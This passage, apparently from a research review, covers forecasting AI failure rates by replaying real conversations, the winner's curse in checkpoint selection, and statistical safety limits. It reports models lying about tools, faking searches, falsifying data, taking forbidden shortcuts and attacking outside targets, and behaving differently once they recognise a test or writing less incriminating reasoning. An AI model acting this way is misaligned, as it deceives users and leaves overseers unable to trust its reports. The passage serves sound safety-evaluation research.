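| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
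| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation correctly predicted that lying about tools would triple. Its worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Using the old rate as the forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about three. Across all categories, that method was never wrong by more than a factor of about five, so someone who cares most about the worst forecast would have preferred it to the simulation.

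The researchers had planned two formal tests. They scored each forecast by how probable it made the observed number of failures. If a forecast gives a rate of *p*, and graders flag *K* of *N* real replies, the score is

−[*K* × ln *p* + (*N* − *K*) × ln(1 − *p*)] / *N*

and lower is better. The researchers averaged this over the categories and calculated how likely an advantage at least as large as the simulation's would be by chance.

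| Version of the forecasts | Against unchanged rates | Against difficult prompts |
|---|---|---|
| March 6, before release | *p* = 0.64 | *p* = 0.13 |
| April 20, outcomes not yet seen | *p* = 0.20 | *p* = 0.006 |
| Final, after corrections | *p* = 0.66 | *p* = 0.047 |

Here *p* measures statistical significance, not a failure rate. The simulation never reliably beat the assumption that nothing would change, and its final average score was slightly worse. The only forecasts made entirely before the release did not reliably beat either alternative. The April forecasts beat the difficult prompts, but correcting the mistakes weakened that result, and Williams and colleagues no longer count it as confirmation.

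The score is a little unfair to the simulation because it depends mostly on common failures. Fabricated facts affected the comparison about 70 times as much as extremism did. The simulation had a smaller error than a forecast of no change in eight of the 11 categories where the real rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5. That is less impressive than it sounds, because a forecast of no change is bound to be wrong in those categories.

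The audit for new failures has had one success so far, also with calculator hacking. The behaviour first appeared in GPT-5.1, and the researchers later showed that an audit of replayed conversations would have found it before release. For GPT-5.4, they found no new kind of misbehaviour in about 700,000 real conversations. Assuming their audit catches anything that appears at least ten times, they concluded that no new kind occurred more than about once in 35,000 replies.

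### Where the errors came from

A forecast can be wrong because users ask the new model different things, or because the simulation differs from the real product. To separate the two, the researchers also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4 after its release. The prompts in this second replay are the right ones, so any remaining error comes from the simulated environment:

forecast rate / real rate = (forecast rate / own-replay rate) × (own-replay rate / real rate)

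The first factor on the right is the error from changed prompts, and the second is the error from the environment. Suppose the forecast is 4 cases per 100,000, the replay of the model's own conversations gives 5, and the real rate is 20. The changed prompts make the forecast too low by a factor of 1.25 and the environment by a factor of 4, which multiply to a factor of 5. The two errors can also go in opposite directions and partly cancel.

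The largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking, came mainly from the environment. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main cause was that they generated replies with different software from what serves users. They have since fixed this mismatch.

This is encouraging because engineers can improve a simulation but can't control what users ask. However, these models were successive versions of one product, released a few months apart. Users might change their prompts much more for a model with new abilities, and the researchers don't claim their results would hold then.

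Failure rates also varied during a single model's deployment, and in the median category they varied more than they did between one model and the next. OpenAI's changes to the models' standing instructions may explain some of this. The researchers now think they should have replayed only the most recent conversations instead of a sample from the whole deployment.

### Comparing candidates on the same conversations

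A lab choosing between checkpoints can replay the same conversations with each one. Errors from the environment should then partly cancel out, because they affect every candidate. Predictions of whether a failure rate will rise or fall already work roughly this way, since they compare simulations of the new and old models.

A lab can also use replays to calculate expected harm. Replays estimate how often each kind of failure occurs in ordinary use, so the lab only has to supply the severity of each kind. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, hateful replies rose by about 21 per 100,000 and needless requests for confirmation fell by about 27. GPT-5.4 is better on these two categories combined if all failures count equally, but worse if a hateful reply does more than 1.3 times as much harm as a needless request. Most people would probably put that ratio far higher.

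The main difficulty is that checkpoints from one training run may be much more alike than successive releases, and the study did not test the method on them. Distinguishing 10 cases per 100,000 from 15 takes about 780,000 replies per candidate, and distinguishing 10 from 20 takes about 235,000, by the sample-size formula for comparing two failure rates. With the few hundred thousand replies that OpenAI typically used, a lab could detect a doubling from 10 per 100,000 but would often miss a smaller change.

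Replaying every checkpoint on this scale would also take a lot of compute, so a lab would probably use the method only on its final candidates. OpenAI released three GPT-5.6 models together in July 2026, but its safety report for them, the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), includes simulations for only the largest.

Severe failures are the hardest to predict. OpenAI says its experiments could predict failure rates only down to about one in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million. In the earlier example, candidate A failed once in 100,000 conversations and candidate B once in a million. In 200,000 replays, A would fail about twice on average and B probably not at all, but there is a 14% chance that A would not fail either. For failures this rare, Williams and colleagues suggest adding stratified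 sampling to the replays.

### Public conversations as a substitute

Outside researchers can't see OpenAI's private conversations, so Williams and colleagues also tried WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users got free access to older ChatGPT models and agreed to let researchers publish what they wrote. The team replayed 100,000 of these conversations with each of three GPT-5-series models.

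Failure rates predicted from WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for rates predicted from recent private data. WildChat-based predictions of which of two models would misbehave less in a given category were right 63.9% of the time, while guessing would be right 50% of the time.

*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the test to five OpenAI models. About 95% of the predictions were within a factor of 11 of the real rate. The predicted and real rankings of the models within each category had an average correlation of 0.57.

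The method's errors were about 37 times larger in the six categories most closely tied to agents (models that carry out tasks with tools) than in the other categories. This is not surprising, because about two thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting.

Graders use a model's private reasoning to detect deception, but outsiders usually can't read that either. Hiding it raised the average error on the misaligned behaviours from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0. The error rose most for concealed uncertainty, where it roughly tripled.

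Sheahan and Carroll also used 10,000 WildChat prompts to compare 15 models from four companies, with a GPT model judging whether each reply was misaligned in any way. Eleven of these models also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented high-stakes situations. The two methods ranked 53 of the 55 possible pairs of models in the same order.

One explanation is that models that behave well in everyday chats also behave well when the stakes are high. Another is that Petri's overall score depends largely on common, minor failures, in which case the agreement is little evidence about severe ones. Sheahan and Carroll don't know which is right. The first explanation would support choosing checkpoints by average score, and it would fit the close match between mean and tail rankings that Abhishek and colleagues found. However, both studies compared models from several companies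 rather than similar checkpoints.

### Replaying the work of agents

An agent may use tools hundreds of times in one task to read files, run programs or send requests over the internet. A lab usually can't recreate all the files and systems those tools interacted with. Letting an unreleased model use the real tools could also cause the harm that the test is meant to predict.

Williams and colleagues therefore had a second language model write the tools' responses. They tested this on about 120,000 coding tasks that OpenAI employees had given to agents, and gave the simulator four aids:

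- the record of the original task, so that it can repeat the same response if the candidate takes the same step
- a copy of the code as it was at the time, in which it can safely run commands
- a database of past tool requests and the responses to them
- read-only access to network services

To check how realistic the simulations were, the researchers showed a judge model pairs of endings to the same task, one real and one simulated, and asked which was real. With none of the aids, the judge picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time. With all four, it picked the simulated one 49.5% of the time, which is close to guessing. When they replayed GPT-5.4's tasks with GPT-5.4 itself, the rates of misbehaviour were close to the real ones.

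The simulated tasks have been easier to spot in tests of later models. The figure was 42% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest GPT-5.6 model, and 42.6% in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). But OpenAI had switched to a newer judge by then, so this may not mean the simulations became less realistic.

For coding agents, OpenAI also grades the severity of each failure from 0 to 4. Level 3 means behaviour that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. These grades make the replays more useful to a lab worried about severe failures. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 misbehaved slightly more than GPT-5.4 in several categories, but that both reached level 3 in about 0.01% of tasks. A simple count of failures would therefore have favoured GPT-5.4, even though serious failures were about as rare in both models.

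The severity grades are less reliable for unfamiliar failures. When OpenAI removed a category from the grader's instructions, the grader still gave 95% of that category's level-3 cases at least a 2, but it gave fewer than half of them a 3.

### Checks on later releases

The method's main advantage is that anyone with the data can check its forecasts, but OpenAI's later reports contain few such checks. In April 2026, OpenAI published forecasts for GPT-5.5 and called the method experimental and sometimes significantly biased. By July, it had changed the simulation so much that it said it could not fairly compare those forecasts with the real rates.

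It instead published a test of the environment, which replayed GPT-5.5's own conversations with GPT-5.5. The median error in the resulting rates was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour. This is an improvement if the worst errors have also shrunk, but it doesn't test a forecast, because the prompts came from the deployment that the researchers were trying to reproduce.

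The closest thing to a later check on these predictions comes from coding agents. Replays of employees' tasks suggested that GPT-5.6 Sol would take level-3 actions more often than GPT-5.5. When OpenAI monitored the model's use inside the company, it saw increases "of similar magnitude", but it gave no figures for them. Some of the replayed tasks also came from employees' use of a nearly finished version of GPT-5.6 Sol, so the prompts were closer to the real ones than a lab could expect before anyone had used the model.

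## How picking the best-looking checkpoint distorts the evidence

Test scores and forecasts always contain some error. When a lab measures a single checkpoint, the error is about as likely to make it look better as worse. When a lab measures many checkpoints and keeps the one with the best result, it tends to keep one that was lucky. On average, the winner's result is better than its true performance, even if every test was fair.

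### Twenty identical checkpoints

Suppose 20 checkpoints are equally safe and each fails on one prompt in 1,000. The lab tests each one on a separate random sample of 1,000 prompts.

- Chance that a given checkpoint shows no failures: 0.999^1,000 ≈ 37%
- Chance that at least one of the 20 shows no failures: 1 − (1 − 0.37)^20 ≈ 99.99%

On average, about seven of the 20 checkpoints will have a perfect record, and there is an 81% chance that at least one will fail three or more times. But over ten million prompts, every checkpoint would fail about 10,000 times, including those with perfect records.

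Selection does help when the checkpoints' true failure rates differ. Suppose ten of the 20 fail only once in 10,000 prompts. Each of these has a 90% chance of showing no failures, against 37% for each of the others. If the lab picks at random among the checkpoints with no failures, it gets one of the safer ten about 71% of the time instead of 50%. An estimated failure rate of zero is still wrong, because a checkpoint picked this way fails on average about once in 2,800 prompts.

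Mean scores have the same problem on a smaller scale. If all 20 checkpoints had a true accuracy of 72% and each answered a different set of 1,000 questions, the best would score roughly two and a half points too high. That error is small relative to the score, whereas a measured failure rate of zero misses the entire true rate. This strengthens the case for ranking by average score when failures are rare, but a lab that accepted a higher failure rate to gain those two and a half points would get no real improvement in accuracy, because the difference is due to chance.

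If the checkpoints all answer the same questions, the distortion shrinks, because an unusually easy set of questions raises every score together.

### The winner's curse and the optimizer's curse

Kagel and Levin, in *Winner's Curse*, trace the idea to 1971, when three petroleum engineers argued that oil companies were earning unexpectedly low returns on offshore leases they had won at auction. The oil was worth about the same to every bidder, but each bidder had its own estimate of how much there was. The winner usually had one of the highest estimates, which was probably too high even if the estimates were right on average. Kagel and Levin use the term "winner's curse" only for cases where bidders fail to allow for this and lose money, though many economists use it for the overestimate.

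The same thing happens without any rivals. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that anyone who estimates the value of several options and picks the highest should expect to be disappointed, even if no estimate is biased. Their example has three options whose estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1. The original paper understated the disappointment because of a simulation error, which the authors fixed in their *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007). These are some of the corrected figures:

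| Gap between neighbouring true values | Average overestimate of the chosen option | Chance of choosing the best option |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

The winner's curse is worst when the options are nearly equal, as checkpoints from one training run often are, and it grows with the number of options. With 20 equally good checkpoints, the selected one's score is too high by about 1.9 standard deviations of measurement error on average.

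Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each measurement with what the lab already knew about such options. In the simplest version, the lab moves each score towards the average of all the candidates:

corrected score = average + [*d*² / (*d*² + *e*²)] × (measured score − average)

Here *d* is the standard deviation of the candidates' true scores and *e* is the standard deviation of the measurement error. Suppose the candidates average 72 and *d* is 1 point. One candidate scores 75 on a short test with an error of 2 points, so its corrected score is 72 + 0.2 × 3 = 72.6. Another scores 74 on a longer test with an error of 1 point, so its corrected score is 72 + 0.5 × 2 = 73. The second candidate is the better choice even though its measured score is lower. If both tests had the same error, the correction would have lowered both scores without changing their order.

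The lab doesn't know *d*. It can estimate *d*² by subtracting *e*² from the variance of the measured scores, but this is imprecise with few candidates. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) tests a correction of this kind on small language models that repeatedly rewrote their own instructions. With 16 test questions, the winning rewrites' measured advantage was 5.0 points too high on average. After the correction, it was within 0.6 points of their advantage on new questions, although the estimates from single runs varied a lot.

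In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimated the size of this effect among finished models on the public leaderboard for SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software tasks on which 173 entries had scores. They repeatedly drew a smaller random sample of the tasks, ranked the entries again, and measured how far the winner's score on the sample exceeded its score on all 500. After scaling this excess to the full test, they estimated that the two tied leaders' score of 79.2% was about 0.9 points too high. Seven of the 13 increases in the top score during 2025 were smaller than 0.9 points.

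The winner's curse affects private tests too, because it comes from chance in which questions a test includes. Secrecy prevents developers from training on the questions, but it doesn't remove that chance.

### What selection gained in real training runs

Chang and colleagues, who found a median gap of 3.5 points between the best and worst checkpoints of a run, also measured how much of that gap a developer could capture. They fine-tuned open models with 1.7 to 14 billion weights, mostly on mathematics. They chose a checkpoint from each finished run by its accuracy on validation questions, then tested it on separate questions. They compared this method with keeping the last checkpoint of the run.

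In a second experiment, they randomly split the test questions into two halves, picked the checkpoint that did best on one half, and compared its lead over the run's last checkpoint on that half with its lead on the other. They did this 200 times for every run.

| Comparison | Difference in accuracy (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing with about 310 validation questions instead of 32 | +0.32 | +0.10 to +0.56 |
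| Choosing with about 310 questions instead of keeping the last checkpoint | +0.01 | −0.33 to +0.35 |
| Best checkpoint on one half against the last checkpoint, measured on the same half | +1.33 | +0.92 to +1.80 |
| The same choice, measured on the other half | +0.05 | −0.22 to +0.34 |

The first two rows cover 60 mathematics runs, and the last two cover 75 runs, including some on common-sense questions. Nearly all of the chosen checkpoint's apparent lead disappeared on questions not used to choose it. More validation data improved the choice slightly, but not by enough to show that choosing was better than keeping the last checkpoint. The researchers then fixed their method in advance for twelve new runs on common-sense questions and got a similar result. Choosing with 1,024 questions beat keeping the last checkpoint by 0.09 points, with an interval from −0.06 to +0.22.

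These intervals are consistent with a small benefit. Selection beat the last checkpoint in nine of 19 mathematics configurations and did worse in ten. But even the top of the main interval is only a tenth of the 3.5-point gap. Part of that gap must be luck, because it compares the highest measured score with the lowest. The last checkpoint is also hard to beat because it has had the most training.

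Choosing a checkpoint by a poor measure can be worse than simply using the last one. When the researchers used a common method, picking the checkpoint that gave the highest probability to the reference answers, their pick was 0.70 points less accurate than the last checkpoint.

Chang and colleagues measured only accuracy, so applying their results to safety is an inference. Severe failures are so rare that luck probably accounts for even more of the winner's lead on safety, unless the run's checkpoints differ far more in safety than in accuracy. The results also weaken the case for insisting on the highest average. If the top scorer's lead is mostly luck, a lab that chooses a safer checkpoint instead loses less than the full gap in scores.

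### Testing the winner again

A lab can avoid the winner's curse by choosing a checkpoint on one set of prompts and measuring it on another, called held-out data. In the example with 20 identical checkpoints, a fresh test of 1,000 prompts has a 63% chance of revealing at least one failure in the chosen checkpoint, and a test of 3,000 has a 95% chance. The rule of three applies to the new result because the lab chose the checkpoint before seeing it. The lab has to leave out the original perfect record, since including it would bring back some of the bias.

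The second test works only if the lab doesn't also use it to choose a checkpoint. Suppose the winner fails on the fresh prompts, so the lab tries other checkpoints until one passes. Each of the identical checkpoints has a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 prompts without a failure, so the lab would find one that passes after fewer than three tries on average. Its perfect record would be very weak evidence of safety, as the winner's was on the first test.

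Hu and Tang measured how much reusing a test many times inflates scores. In each round, a model wrote four new versions of its instructions and kept the best one if it beat the current version on a fixed set of questions. After up to 20 rounds with 16 questions, the final score was 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on 600 held-out questions. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points. The study changed the model's instructions, not its weights, but a lab that checks every training change against the same test is doing something similar.

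Scoring the first and last versions on 64 unused questions removed the bias on average. But a single estimate of the improvement was still off by about 6 points, because small tests are noisy, even held-out ones. Hu and Tang also tried stricter rules for accepting a new version, but these did not reliably lead to better final versions.

A lab can't use held-out prompts to choose a checkpoint. This seems to matter little for accuracy. In the mathematics runs of Chang and colleagues, using about ten times as many validation questions improved the chosen checkpoint by only a third of a point. It matters much more for rare failures, because the lab may need millions of prompts to choose a checkpoint and millions more to test it.

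Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, make better use of limited evaluation data by splitting it many times. The developer first fixes a shortlist of candidates. In each split, one part of the data determines how much weight each candidate gets, and the other part scores the weighted result. The average score across splits shows how well this way of selecting performs on new data. A lab could use this average to decide whether selection is worth doing at all, but it doesn't measure the particular checkpoint the lab would release, which still needs its own test.

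### When a model recognises the test

More data and fresh prompts reduce errors from chance, but they don't help if a model behaves differently because it recognises that it is being tested. Researchers call this recognition "evaluation awareness".

Suppose one checkpoint misbehaves in 2% of cases whether or not it is being tested. Another misbehaves in 0.5% of cases when it recognises a test and in 4% otherwise. If the second checkpoint recognises every test prompt, the lab will pick it, even though it misbehaves twice as often in real use. A larger test of the same kind, or a retest of the winner, would only make the lab more confident in the wrong choice.

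Ordinary tests are easy for a model to recognise. Williams and colleagues took records of GPT-5.2 completing six kinds of evaluation and talking to real users, and asked a separate copy of the model whether each one came from a test. It classified 98.9% to 100% of records from each kind of evaluation as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations and 5.12% of replayed ones. The difference seemed to come largely from obvious features such as exam-style questions. In many of the real conversations it mistook for tests, people were trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

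These figures show that the model can tell the difference when asked, but not that it usually thinks about the matter or acts on it. In 26.8% of runs on evaluations for scheming (secretly working against the developer's wishes), GPT-5.2 explicitly considered in its written reasoning that its alignment was being tested. The share was 1.2% on evaluations for reward hacking (cheating to get a high score) and 0.018% in real conversations. A lab that relies on scheming tests therefore has more reason to worry than the other two figures suggest.

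Replaying real conversations avoids most of the features that reveal a test, but it is less convincing for agents. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra describes a simulation of 54,218 coding tasks. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of them, compared with 2.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 0.76% in the original work. Astra also had 53% fewer serious failures than Sol, or about 57% fewer when OpenAI excluded tasks where either model's reasoning showed such awareness.

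This is decent evidence that the improvement is real, but it covers only awareness that a model writes down. OpenAI also found that Astra is less likely than Sol to write incriminating information in its reasoning, so a lack of written suspicion is weaker evidence than it was for earlier models.

In one evaluation described in the system card, OpenAI planted a forbidden shortcut in hacking exercises. Sol attacked it in 55.4% of runs, and Astra never did. OpenAI says this does not establish that Astra would respect every boundary in real use, because the evaluation covers only two planted services in unusually hard exercises.

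Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tests models for deception, was more doubtful about its own results. It had three days to test a near-final version of Astra. In one task, Astra falsified data in 0.17% of runs, compared with 36% for Sol. But across Apollo's tests, Astra's reasoning included a statement that it was being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at one high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. Because of this and the short testing period, Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment.

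A model that recognises a test can also look worse than it is. The UK's AI Security Institute gave Astra simulated hacking exercises whose rules did not mention internet access, and the model attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs. It often considered that the situation might be simulated, but the institute doesn't yet know how much this affected the model's behaviour. If the model attacked only because it thought there would be no real consequences, a lab comparing checkpoints on this test might reject the better one.

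Selection can favour a checkpoint that behaves well only in tests if, and only if, the candidates differ in how they respond to being tested. Checkpoints from different points in one run plausibly differ in this way, because OpenAI found that reasoning about how the model would be graded or monitored increased slightly during Astra's training. Neither OpenAI report measures whether choosing among checkpoints makes the problem worse.

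### Selecting with a safety test or training against it

A lab with a test for misalignment (aims that conflict with what the developers intended) can test finished models and discard those that fail, or it can make passing the test part of the training goal. *Validating against a Misalignment Detector Is Very Different to Training against One* (MacDermott, 2025) argues that discarding models that fail is a good idea, but training models to pass is doomed.

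In MacDermott's example, a lab has many ideas for training an aligned model, but only 10% of them work. Of the models it trains, 90% of the aligned ones and 10% of the misaligned ones pass its test. If the lab trained 1,000 models, 100 would be aligned and 90 of those would pass. Of the 900 misaligned models, 90 would also pass. A model that passes therefore has a 50% chance of being aligned, up from 10% before selection.

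Suppose the lab instead trains each model to pass the test. MacDermott assumes that a small change to the weights is enough to make a misaligned model pass. Training would probably make that change, so the misaligned models would start passing but stay misaligned. Nearly every model would pass, and the chance that a passing model is aligned would still be about 10%. Selection avoids this problem because it only accepts or rejects models trained without the test.

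MacDermott concedes that the benefit of selection depends on the numbers. If only 1% of models are aligned and aligned models are only twice as likely to pass, selection raises the chance of getting an aligned model to just 2%. Evaluation awareness could limit the benefit too, because a misaligned model that recognises the test may pass as often as an aligned one. Real developers also use earlier results to decide what to try next and look for the highest score, rather than sampling at random. This could cause some overfitting to the test, although MacDermott thinks it is a much smaller problem in practice.

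A more serious objection for a lab choosing between checkpoints is that the candidates are not independent. A commenter on MacDermott's post pointed out that either many alignment ideas will work or almost none will. Twenty checkpoints from one run are even more likely to succeed or fail together. Suppose there is a 10% chance that all 20 are aligned and a 90% chance that none is, while the test's errors are still independent. If all 20 are misaligned, there is an 88% chance that at least one passes. A lab that releases any checkpoint that passes would then have only about an 11% chance of releasing an aligned one, compared with 10% if it didn't test at all.

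The remedy here is to look at all 20 results. If the checkpoints are aligned, about 18 should pass, and if they are misaligned, only about two should. A single pass among many failures is a reason to distrust the whole run.

*When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to MacDermott, argues that neither approach is always better. The odds that a model is aligned after passing a test are

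odds before the test × (chance that an aligned model passes / chance that a misaligned model passes)

Training on the test usually makes the test less informative, but it may raise the share of models that are aligned. In MacDermott's example, selection raises the odds that a model is aligned from 1 to 9 to even. If training made the test useless, it would still be better than selection if it raised the share of aligned models from 10% to 60%, but not if it raised the share only to 20%. The reply suggests that training on a test early on might improve a model's values before they become fixed, while a more capable model later in training might just learn to pass. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* also argues that training on imperfect measures of good behaviour can help produce good behaviour. Neither post reports an experiment that would settle how often this happens.

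In MacDermott's example only 18% of models pass, so a lab would have to train five or six on average to get one that does. Few labs would do this if a training run costs billions of dollars. Choosing among the checkpoints of one run is much cheaper, but as the correlated example shows, they may be too similar for the choice to make much difference.

A lab with several tests can combine the two approaches by training on some and keeping others only for the final choice. The reserved tests must be different enough that training on the first group doesn't also teach the model to pass them. The reply also recommends using a good test on trial runs to find out which training methods tend to fail, then dropping those methods. This gets more from the test than repeatedly discarding models and hoping the next one passes.

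## Setting a safety limit first and maximising capability within it

The main compromise between capability and caution is to set a safety limit and pick the most capable checkpoint that meets it. Statisticians have methods for doing this with guarantees, though the guarantees are narrower than they first appear.

### The procedure

1. **Choose harms and limits.** For each kind of severe failure, the lab writes down the highest rate it will accept. It also chooses *δ*, the chance it will accept of wrongly passing a candidate.
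2. **Test every candidate** on prompts drawn at random from the expected use.
3. **Compute an upper bound** on each candidate's failure rate.
4. **Discard** every candidate whose bound is above the limit.
5. **Take the most capable survivor.**
6. **Retest it** on fresh data.
7. **Release nothing** if no candidate survives.

If a candidate fails *x* times in *n* conversations, the upper bound on its failure rate is the rate at which the chance of seeing *x* or fewer failures drops to *δ*. With no failures and *δ* = 0.05, the bound is roughly 3/*n*, which is known as the rule of three.

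Suppose the limit is 10 failures per 10,000 conversations, *δ* is 5%, and the lab tests three candidates on 10,000 conversations each.

| Candidate | Mean score | Failures | Bound if tested alone | Bound when testing all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 74 | 4 | 9.2 | 10.9 |
| G | 73 | 2 | 6.3 | 7.8 |
| H | 70 | 0 | 3.0 | 4.1 |

The lab discards F and picks G. F's measured rate is less than half the limit, but the lab can't rule out that its true rate is above the limit.

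The bounds in the last column already hold for whichever survivor the lab picks. The retest is still useful because it can catch mistakes in the first test and gives a capability score free of the winner's curse. If G fails the retest, moving on to H adds another chance of error, which the lab should allow for in advance.

If the lab releases nothing, it should hold the model already in service to the same limit.

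### Correcting for many candidates

The bounds rise with the number of candidates because each test is another chance for an unsafe model to pass by luck. If each of 20 unsafe candidates has a 5% chance of passing, there is a 64% chance that at least one does.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides *δ* by the number of candidates, *K*. For a candidate with no failures, the bound is then approximately

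ln(*K*/*δ*) / *n*

With 1,000 trials and a *δ* of 5%, this is about 3 per 1,000 for one candidate and 6 per 1,000 when the lab screens 20 together. It grows slowly after that, reaching 9 per 1,000 for 400 candidates.

Holm's method is less strict than Bonferroni and gives the same protection. For each candidate, the lab calculates the chance of seeing so few failures if the true rate were exactly at the limit. This is about 0.005% for H, 0.3% for G and 2.9% for F. Under Bonferroni, each figure must be below 5%/3, or about 1.7%, so F doesn't pass. Under Holm's method, the lab compares the figures, from smallest to largest, with 5%/3, 5%/2 and 5%, stopping at the first figure that is too high. F passes, and the lab can release it instead of G.

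Neither method makes rare failures easier to measure. To show that each of 20 candidates fails less than once in a million conversations, the lab would have to run about six million conversations per candidate without a failure. For the most severe harms, the lab would have to set the limit on a milder and more common failure, or rely on a forecast whose errors these bounds don't cover.

### Why not subtract a penalty for harm?

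A lab could instead use a weighted sum, subtracting a penalty for each failure from the capability score, but enough capability could then offset any amount of harm. With a penalty of one point per failure in 10,000 conversations, F, G and H get 70, 71 and 70, so G wins again. A new candidate with a mean score of 95 and 20 failures would get 75 and rank first, despite failing at twice the permitted rate.

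A supporter of expected value would say this is correct if the penalty reflects the real harm. They could add that a limit has the opposite fault, because it gives no credit for being safer than required. H never failed, but this doesn't help it against G under the limit. H would win with a penalty above 1.5 points per failure.

Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, give a more practical argument for limits. In their example, an employer predicts job applicants' aptitude from their résumés. Ordinary line-fitting favoured one group over another by an average of 0.67 points, on a scale from about −3 to 3. Getting this gap below 0.1 with a penalty required a weight of about 4.9. The researchers could find that weight only because they had invented the data and could generate as much as they liked. An employer can probably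 say what gap is acceptable, but has no way of knowing what weight would achieve it.

This is a good argument when nobody can say how bad a failure is compared with a loss of accuracy. It is weaker if the lab has a credible estimate of harm, because the lab can then use that estimate to decide how much weight to give safety relative to accuracy.

### Guarantees from testing one candidate or many

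Thomas and colleagues call their approach Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. The user supplies data, a measure *g* of bad behaviour for which zero or less is acceptable, and *δ*. The algorithm splits the data in two. It uses the first part to find one promising solution and the second to test whether that solution is safe. If the test doesn't give enough confidence, the algorithm returns "No Solution Found". The guarantee is

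Pr(*g*(returned solution) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − *δ*

This limits how often the procedure returns an unacceptable solution. It doesn't mean that a returned solution misbehaves in at most 5% of cases. The limit also depends on the data being independent and representative of later use. Some versions, called quasi-Seldonian, rely on convenient approximations.

In one experiment, the researchers predicted the university grades of 43,303 Brazilian students from their entrance exams. Three standard methods predicted grades that were too high for men and too low for women. The Seldonian versions kept the difference between the average errors for men and women within 0.05 grade points, with about 95% confidence.

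In another experiment, algorithms adjusted insulin doses for a simulated person with diabetes. The standard algorithm often proposed treatments that made low blood sugar more common, even though its objective included a penalty for low blood sugar. The Seldonian algorithm never did so in 200 trials, and it found improvements with one to five months of data. This shows that a penalty alone can fail. However, the standard algorithm also had no safety test, so the experiment doesn't separate the benefit of a limit from the benefit of requiring strong evidence.

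A Seldonian algorithm tests only one solution, so it doesn't need to correct for testing many candidates. But if that solution fails, the algorithm returns nothing, even when the second-best candidate would have passed.

*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) tests a whole list of settings instead. The user supplies a trained model, the list, test data, a limit on the error rate and *δ*. For each setting, the method checks whether the data are strong enough to reject the hypothesis that the error rate is above the limit. After correcting for the number of settings, it returns all those that pass. With probability at least 1 − *δ*, every returned setting is within the limit, so the user may pick any of them, even by comparing their performance on the same data.

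The method can also enforce several limits at once. A setting must pass all of them, so *δ* doesn't have to be divided among the harms. A lab with limits on five kinds of failure therefore doesn't need a stricter test for each one than a lab with a single limit, although each limit is another way for a candidate to fail.

If the user can guess in advance which settings are safest, they also don't need the correction for testing many settings. The user fixes an order before seeing the data, tests each setting at the full *δ*, and stops at the first failure. A bad order can exclude useful settings, because one early failure rules out every setting after it.

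The guarantee assumes that the test examples are independent and come from the same population as later ones. The experiments used image classifiers and medical spending data. In one experiment with two limits and a *δ* of 10%, the chosen settings broke a limit in 10% of repeated trials, exactly the failure rate the guarantee allows.

Laufer-Goldshtein, Fisch and colleagues (2022), in *Efficiently Controlling Multiple Risks with Pareto Testing*, combine the two approaches. They use part of the data to find the settings that no other setting beats on every measure, and order them from most to least promising. They then test them in that order on the rest of the data. The guarantee and assumptions are the same as for Learn then Test.

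They tried this on BERT, an older language model, with 6,480 combinations of ways to skip some of its computation. With that many candidates, Bonferroni would raise the bound after 1,000 trials without a failure to about 12 per 1,000. They limited the loss of accuracy and minimised computation within that limit. On all five text tasks, their method found settings that used less computation than those found by other methods with guarantees. Simply picking the setting that used the least computation among those that appeared to meet the limit broke it more often than the permitted 10%.

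### Guarantees for language models

These methods limit an average error rate, which may not be what a lab cares about most. *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) limits CVaR instead. Its method adds a filter to one model rather than choosing between checkpoints. The model keeps generating responses until an automatic grader gives one a low enough harm score.

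The user supplies prompts, several responses to each, human ratings of those responses, the automatic grader, a limit and *δ*. The method picks the loosest filter setting at which the upper bound on CVaR is within the limit, provided the bound is also within the limit at every stricter setting. With probability at least 1 − *δ*, the CVaR of the human-rated harm is within the limit, even if the automatic grader often disagrees with people. This guarantee is only approximate for the main version unless the number of rated prompts is very large, but two more cautious versions have guarantees for any number of rated prompts.

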